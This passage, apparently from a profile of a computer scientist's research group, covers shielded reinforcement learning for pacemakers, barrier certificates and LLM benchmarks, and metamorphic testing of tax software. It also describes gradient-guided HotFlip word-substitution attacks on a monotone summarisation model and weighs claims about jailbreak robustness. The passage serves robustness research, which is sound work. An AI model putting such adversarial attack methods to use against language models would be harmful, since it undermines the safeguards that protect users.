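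Dole and colleagues translate the formulas into an automaton that follows the events. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With hand-made rewards, an engineer would have to decide how many points to deduct for an early pulse compared with a late one. No algorithm can handle all of duration calculus, so the researchers allow time measurements to start only at an observed event or at a whole number on a global clock, and they exclude formulas that add up separate stretches of time. The agent then loses nothing by waiting only whole numbers of time units, which leaves a finite problem for Q-learning. Players in Trivedi's timed games similarly lose nothing by moving at the edge of a region.

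The simulated heart is a timed automaton too. In each cycle it beats at a random time, up to a fixed maximum, and a pulse from the pacemaker starts a new cycle. The agent was not given the pacing interval or the refractory period and had to learn them from its rewards.

| Refractory period | Pacing interval | States in the product | Training episodes | Learned probability of meeting the requirements |
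|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 884 | 250,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14 | 2,882 | 5,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 16 | 4,360 | 10,000,000 | 0.00 |

A model checker confirmed that a probability of 1 was possible in all five settings. The failed training run took 9 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for half as many episodes in the setting above it. Its episodes probably ended in a violation almost immediately, as happened in one of the team's grid tests, so the agent never found behavior worth repeating.

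Dole and colleagues compared the agent only with the model checker's optimum, not with an existing pacemaker. The experiment could not have shown an improvement on existing pacemakers, because the specification describes what a basic pacemaker of this type already does. The work is also very far from use in patients. The intervals were at most 16 abstract time units, the heart made one random choice per cycle, and the device had no modern features such as a faster rate during exercise. Dole and colleagues call for rigorous checks of any learned design, and add that the maker of a life-sustaining device must show the US regulator, the FDA, that the device is safe and effective.

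### Shields and clinicians' demonstrations

The team's next paper, *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (Dole, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), makes a case for learning a new way of pacing patients whose heart regularly drops a beat, for example every third one. A standard pacemaker fills the gap, but it times the pulse to meet safety requirements, not to match the patient's own rhythm, and patients can feel the difference. A learned pacemaker might also use fewer pulses and so less battery power, which matters because each pacemaker replacement carries a 2.2% risk of infection and a 0.4% risk of death, according to figures the paper cites.

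The new requirements cover dual-chamber pacemakers, which sense and pace both the atrium and the ventricle. They come from a specification in ordinary English that the manufacturer Boston Scientific released in 2007. Each heartbeat restarts the timing, so the formulas only need to cover a bounded stretch of events. This allowed Dole and colleagues to use more of duration calculus than before, including accumulated time. They translated the formulas into stopwatch automata, whose clocks can pause. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton accepts at least one input, but for automata without loops the problem is solvable, though NP-complete.

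An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, which is unacceptable in a patient. Dole and colleagues compute a "shield" from the requirements, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation and leaves the agent to learn among the rest. They present this as a proof of concept and sketch how an adaptive pacemaker could use it. The shield can enforce only written requirements, and its guarantee depends on the underlying heart model.

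Writing the requirements is slow and prone to mistakes. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead learns "reward machines", automata that give rewards in response to events, from demonstrations of correct pacing. Komp's dissertation, *From Text to Life* (2024), brings this line of work together and also explores whether language models can extract formal requirements from demonstrations by cardiac clinicians. Learning from demonstrations saves labour, but the resulting reward machine may be wrong in situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

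In 2025 the work moved closer to clinical use, though it was not tried in patients. Komp and Trivedi worked with cardiology researchers at the university's medical campus to review safe RL methods for choosing the settings of implanted devices. In *Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) warn that an algorithm exploring without constraints could harm the patient by automatically changing some settings.

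### Barrier certificates and BarrierBench

A shield for a pacemaker deals mainly with events and timers, but many controllers steer quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature. A "barrier certificate" can prove that such a system is safe. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B must be at most 0 wherever the system can start and above 0 wherever it is unsafe. If time moves in steps, B must never increase from one step to the next. If time is continuous, B must be falling whenever it equals 0. B then starts at or below 0 and can never rise above it, which proves that the system stays safe forever without simulating any runs. The proof holds for the mathematical model of the controlled system and covers only safety, so a controller that never reaches its goal can still have a certificate.

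Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. At each step, the state (x₁, x₂) becomes (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The system starts with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. It is unsafe if x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The certificate is

B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5.

B is at most 0.16 + 0.3025 − 0.5 = −0.0375 at the start and at least 0.2025 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.0625 in the unsafe region. Each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of what it was, so B never increases.

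Checking a certificate is often much easier than finding one, which usually requires an expert to guess a suitable form for B. Trivedi and three co-authors wrote *BarrierBench* to test whether language models can make such guesses. The co-authors were Soudjani, who also worked with him on learning without resets, and Ali Taheri and Alireza Taban of Isfahan University of Technology. The benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model must design a controller as well as a certificate.

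Taheri and colleagues built a framework of three agents around the language model. The first looks up a similar problem that the framework has already solved. The second proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. The third tests the proposal on 5,000 sample points and then passes it to a solver, which searches for a state that violates a condition or proves that none exists. If the proposal fails, the violated conditions and counterexamples go back to the second agent, which gets up to five rounds, each with one new proposal and up to four revisions.

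| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. With the framework, Claude solved 49 systems at the first attempt, only 8 more than with a single prompt, and another 41 after at least one failure. The comparison does not quite establish Taheri and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot design certificates reliably on their own. The framework allowed up to 25 proposals and the single prompt only one, and the researchers did not test how many systems 25 independent guesses would solve. Far stronger models have also been released since.

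The ten systems that Claude did not solve have complex dynamics, including combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. The model either found no valid certificate or proposed one that the solver could not check in time. Using an unreliable model is safe here because wrong guesses fail the solver's check. One weakness is that the framework sometimes gives the solver a polynomial approximation of functions such as sine. A proof about the approximation applies to the real system only if it also accounts for the error.

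## Tax software, language models, the research group and Trivedi's stated views

Tax programs have no specification as exact as the conditions for a barrier certificate, which are precise enough for a solver to check. Trivedi works on this problem with Saeid Tizpaz-Niari, a former doctoral student who is now on the faculty of the University of Illinois Chicago. Tizpaz-Niari's 2020 dissertation was about performance debugging, which looks for why a program is slow on some inputs, and side channels, through which differences in running time can reveal secret data. CUPLV lists a 2018 paper in which he, Trivedi and others used decision trees for performance debugging, and the tax research also uses decision trees.

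### Testing without correct answers

US tax law has more than 2,600 pages of statutes, or nearly 9,000 pages with regulations, rulings and clarifications. Working out one person's correct bill takes legal and accounting expertise, so doing it for thousands of test cases is too expensive. Software testers call the lack of a source of correct outputs, or oracle, the oracle problem. Real tax returns are private, so testers can't use them instead.

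Errors matter because the taxpayer is liable for them. The US Tax Court ruled in 2013 that misusing tax software, even accidentally, is no defence against penalties. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) write that people on low incomes are more likely to use free programs, which may not be rigorously developed. They cite a study in which Nina Olson, the National Taxpayer Advocate, tried several programs for the 2005 tax year on four invented taxpayers. Several never asked about relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, so people entitled to it would have missed it.

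Metamorphic testing gets round the oracle problem by comparing outputs for related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.7, but a correct program must give the same answer for 1.7 and 1.7 + 2π. In the same way, a tester who does not know what either of two taxpayers owes may still know which of them should owe less. If two people differ only in age, for example, the older one's refund should be at least as large. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues write this as

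∀x, y: (x ≡ y except in age) ∧ age(x) ≥ age(y) → F(x) ≥ F(y),

where F is the refund that the program computes. A single pair that violates the formula reveals a bug.

They justify the approach by the legal doctrine of precedent, under which courts should decide similar cases similarly. The connection is loose, because their comparisons come from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) forms and publications rather than court decisions. The method needs only a rule that clearly favours one taxpayer over another, whatever its legal source.

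With the help of tax experts, the team wrote 16 such relations for the 2020 tax year and adapted them to 2018, 2019 and 2021. Their tool, Tenforty (after Form 1040, the individual tax return), generates random taxpayers, changes the relevant details and compares the results. It then fits a decision tree to the passed and failed cases, which gives the developer a short description of when the program fails.

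They tried it on OpenTaxSolver, a free open-source program. Many of the bugs concerned the earned income tax credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020 a married couple filing jointly could claim it only if their adjusted gross income was $56,844 or less. The program's 2020 version failed every test of this rule because it did not check the limit properly, although the 2018 and 2019 versions had passed. It also gave the credit to most married people who filed separately, none of whom were eligible that year. The decision tree showed that the program behaved correctly only when income was below $16,720 and the refund was below $80. Other failures occurred when refunds were very close to zero, or after an update let users choose a particular treatment.

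Passing these tests does not prove a program correct. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues show that finding a violation is PSPACE-hard, so an exhaustive search is impractical and Tenforty has to sample. However, it needs no access to confidential returns, and *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) suggests extending it to commercial programs.

The IRS invited the team to present its work on tax software at a research conference in June 2024, according to CU Boulder's *Holding tax software accountable* (2024). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a joint project by Trivedi, Tizpaz-Niari and the psychologist Krystia Reed on the accountability of tax software. Reed studies how human experts make the same decisions as the software, according to UTEP's *Congratulations to Dr. Reed*, which also describes the NSF project.

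### A bug that pairs of taxpayers cannot reveal

Comparing taxpayers two at a time misses some errors in tax software. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi, Saha and Tizpaz-Niari, 2025) gives the example of a single person with $20,000 of taxable income. The rate is 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, so the tax is $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything gives $2,400. Checking that more income never means less tax does not find the error, because the faulty bill also rises with income.

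Comparing rates of increase does find it. Take three incomes, two within the lowest bracket and one above it:

| Taxable income | Correct tax | Tax at a flat 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500 | $600 |
| $11,600 | $1,160 | $1,392 |
| $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 |

Between $5,000 and $11,600, the correct tax rises by 10 cents per extra dollar. Between $5,000 and $20,000 it rises by 11.1 cents on average, because part of that income falls in the higher bracket. The faulty program adds 12 cents in both cases, so it misses the jump that the law requires. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues call such tests "higher-order" metamorphic relations. (One formula in their paper does not do what they intend. It compares two rates within the same bracket and requires them to differ by less than 0.12, but under a flat tax they do not differ at all, so the faulty program would pass. Their test across a bracket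 boundary works.)

They use three kinds of test because a program can get different parts of a calculation wrong separately. For example, a tax credit for students covers all of the first $2,000 of expenses and a quarter of the next $2,000. The credit should therefore grow at a constant rate up to $2,000 of expenses, grow more slowly after that, and stop growing at $4,000, when it reaches its maximum of $2,500.

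Even these tests miss some errors. A program that added $100 to everybody's bill would pass them all, because the extra $100 cancels out when one bill is subtracted from another. A program with incorrect brackets of 11% and 13% would also show a jump in the right place. To catch such errors, somebody still has to work out some correct bills by hand.

### Synedrion

In the same paper, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use these tests to help language models write tax software. Their system, Synedrion, appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026 and consists of five agents, each of them a language model with its own role:

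- A tax expert turns the legal text into structured data, such as a list of brackets and rates, and describes each function that the program needs.
- Two coders write the functions in Python. The second one revises the first one's work if it is not good enough.
- A senior coder reviews their code and repairs it when later tests fail.
- A metamorphic agent works out test cases from the tax rules, runs them and reports any violations to the senior coder.

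The researchers tested the system on six scenarios from the 2021 tax year, ranging from simple brackets to retirement withdrawals with penalties and exceptions. They wrote a reference program by hand and used it to produce test cases. Each setup generated ten programs per scenario. The table shows the share of test cases that each setup's worst program passed in the hardest scenario, retirement withdrawals.

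| Setup | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, told to reason before coding | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Synedrion without the metamorphic agent | 45% | 72% | 78% |
| With comparisons of two taxpayers | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| With comparisons of rates | 69% | 88% | 93% |

In the headline result, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, reached a worst case of 45% within Synedrion, against 9–15% for the larger GPT-4o and Claude alone. With Synedrion, it beat GPT-4o alone in all six scenarios but Claude alone in only two. In three of the other four, Claude's worst program passed at least 96% of the tests.

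Most of the improvement in the hardest scenario came before any metamorphic testing. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues attribute much of this to the tax expert, but they added it and the senior coder together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The metamorphic agent clearly improved the results further, but in the hardest scenario it also raised the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) from about 111,000 to 450,000. The researchers did not test the single models with a similar number of tokens, which is also a weakness of the comparison in *BarrierBench*.

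All these models are now old, and current ones may need much less of this scaffolding. But better models do not remove the oracle problem, because somebody still has to find out whether the resulting program is right. A program that fails 7% of its tests is not fit for filing tax returns, and the tests depend on a reference program that the researchers checked carefully but did not prove correct.

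### Monotone language models

Synedrion tests what a language model has written, but Trivedi has also worked on changing the model itself. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) note in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* that small, carefully chosen changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. They aim to limit this through the network's structure instead of further training on known attacks.

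A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers an output. By analogy, more evidence should not weaken a conclusion, and an added safety instruction should not make a language model more permissive. But the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so Cooper and colleagues constrain only part of the network. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers then process each word's representation separately. The researchers make the feed-forward layers monotone and leave the attention layers unconstrained so that they can handle negation.

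They do so by ruling out negative weights. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b and passes the result through a function that never decreases. Raising b then lowers the output. With 2a + 3b, raising either input can only raise the output or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of any stack of such units. To keep the weights positive during training, the researchers let the training algorithm adjust an ordinary number v and use

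w = log(1 + eᵛ)

as the weight. This is positive for every v. For example, it turns −2 into about 0.13 and 3 into about 3.05.

The constraint applies only to chosen directions in the model's internal representation. If h is the representation of a word, a fixed matrix A extracts coordinates Ah, which are meant to measure properties such as the strength of a claim. The layer computes h + A⁺g(Ah), where g is the monotone network and A⁺ maps its output back to the representation space. Since AA⁺ is the identity, the new coordinates are Ah + g(Ah), and raising any old coordinate cannot lower any new one.

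Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the whole model monotone. Attention determines which coordinates a safety instruction raises, if any, and can reverse the effect in the next layer. A stricter prompt is therefore not mathematically guaranteed to produce a more cautious answer, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

They modified T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarise news articles. They then attacked it with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients (how strongly each input affects the error) to choose up to five words to replace. On 100 articles, the attack succeeded 69% of the time against the original model and 19% of the time against the modified, monotone one. It succeeded 63% of the time against an ordinary T5-small with similar extra training, which is a fairer comparison. The monotone model's summaries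 were slightly worse, scoring 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 25.0 for the ordinary model with extra training and 26.6 for the original.

Cooper and colleagues define a successful attack in one place as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10%, and in another as one that raises the model's prediction error by more than 10%. Their figures fit the second definition. Both definitions measure damage to a summary, not harmful output, so "success" here has little to do with safety. The other attack they tried, a fixed string of words placed before every article, raised the error by less than 1% on all three models, so this result gives almost no evidence about which model is more robust. Cooper and colleagues present their results as relevant to jailbreaks, although neither attack is a jailbreak.

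It is also unclear why HotFlip failed. HotFlip uses gradients to find its targets, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint can weaken gradients by pushing units into a range where their output hardly changes. The model may be harder to fool, or it may still have weak points that this kind of attack cannot find. Attacks that do not use gradients would help to decide, as would trying the word replacements that worked against the ordinary model. Cooper and colleagues name larger models and stronger theoretical guarantees as the next steps.

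Trivedi's latest work on language models is about efficiency. As a transformer reads, it stores "keys" and "values" for each token and consults them when processing later tokens. In *KV-Fold*, Nadali and Trivedi (2026) split a long text into chunks and process each chunk together with everything stored from the earlier ones, without retraining the model. They report that the drift this introduces soon levels off, even over long chains of chunks, and that the model can still retrieve exact details from far back. The store keeps growing with the text, whereas streaming methods limit memory but lose information.

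### The research group

Trivedi's group, Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence, is part of CUPLV. Its page at the University of Colorado Boulder describes four themes: formal methods for RL, trustworthy reasoning with language models, software accountability, and safe and secure control systems. The accountability theme covers tax, juvenile justice and public services. The group's work on language models combines them with logic solvers and divides planning, reasoning and explanation among several agents.

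The RL theme includes unusual ways of discounting future rewards. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), Trivedi and his co-authors study an agent that acts for several people, some more patient than others. They give climate policy and AI alignment as examples. The agent tries to maximise the sum of everyone's discounted rewards, and the best strategy may depend on how much time has passed, even if everyone receives the same rewards.

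A small example shows why. Two people value a reward t steps away at 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ of its size. The agent repeatedly chooses between 4 points now and 5 points one step later, and each choice takes two steps. At the start, 4 points now are worth 4 · (1 + 1) = 8 to the pair, and 5 points a step later are worth 5 · (0.5 + 0.9) = 7, so the agent should take the 4. Two steps later, the same options are worth 4 · (0.25 + 0.81) = 4.24 and 5 · (0.125 + 0.729) = 4.27, so it should wait. The choice changes because the impatient person's share of the total shrinks over time. A strategy that depends only on the current state cannot make this switch. The paper also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any such strategy achieves a given total, so restricting the agent to these strategies does not make the problem easy.

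The group's most recent membership list, from October 2025, names two postdoctoral researchers, John Komp and Shadi Tasdighi-Kalat, who both earned their doctorates in the group. It also names four doctoral students: David Baines (RL for finance), Amin Falah (RL in continuous time), Alireza Nadali (transfer learning for control) and Lekai Chen (language models and formal languages). Nadali was still at Boulder in May 2026, when *KV-Fold* came out.

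Several former students have gone into industry. Mateo Perez, who began working with Trivedi and Somenzi as an undergraduate in 2018 and completed his doctorate in 2025, founded the company Jazzberry. Taylor Dohmen is a research scientist at 3M, Devendra Bhave works at MathWorks, and Tianhan Lu works at Meta. Lu won a young researcher award at the SAS conference in 2021 for a paper with Trivedi and Evan Chang on calculating limits on the resources a program uses. Vishnu Murali, whose dissertation was about safety proofs that go beyond barrier certificates, stayed in Boulder as a postdoc.

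Alvaro Velasquez, also at Boulder, co-advises Chen and co-authored both the work on learning without resets and the paper on monotone language models.

### Public statements on AI

Trivedi's fullest public comments on AI date from 2022, when the NSF gave him a CAREER award of $600,000 over five years. In CU Boulder's *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award*, he objects that after training a neural network "you do not know what has been learned". A network may recognise cats without being able to explain what makes something a cat. He also worries that unless people everywhere get access to AI, it will remain confined to uses that attract large investments. He is enthusiastic about the technology itself, and calls computers "little engines of creativity".

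The award supports two main technical aims. The first is to free programmers from designing rewards by instinct. Trivedi compares RL to training a dog, which may learn to bark at food if the reward comes at the wrong moment. The second is to split large problems into smaller ones that call each other, solve them separately and combine the solutions, which should also make the result easier to explain. Recursive Q-learning, published in the year of the award, works toward the second aim. The project presents such abstractions as an alternative to traditional neural networks, but much of his later work uses neural networks and adds formal structure or checks to them.

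In 2024 he applied the case for precise specifications to the law. He told CU Boulder that if the government's tax rules were written as code and proved correct, the code "could stand in for the text that the government releases". He believes that people could examine such code for unfairness and discrimination more easily than ordinary legal language. They could certainly run experiments on it. But where the legal text is ambiguous, whoever writes the code has to choose one reading, and a proof of correctness would show only that the code matches that reading.

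On his home page at the University of Colorado Boulder, Trivedi contrasts his work with the AI industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. He describes his aim as "principled interaction with AI", meaning that people can state goals and limits precisely enough to check whether a system respects them. He would use formal languages, automata and logic to turn vague instructions into specifications, and people and AI systems would then write programs together. He has no known talks or posts specifically about AI risk or regulation.
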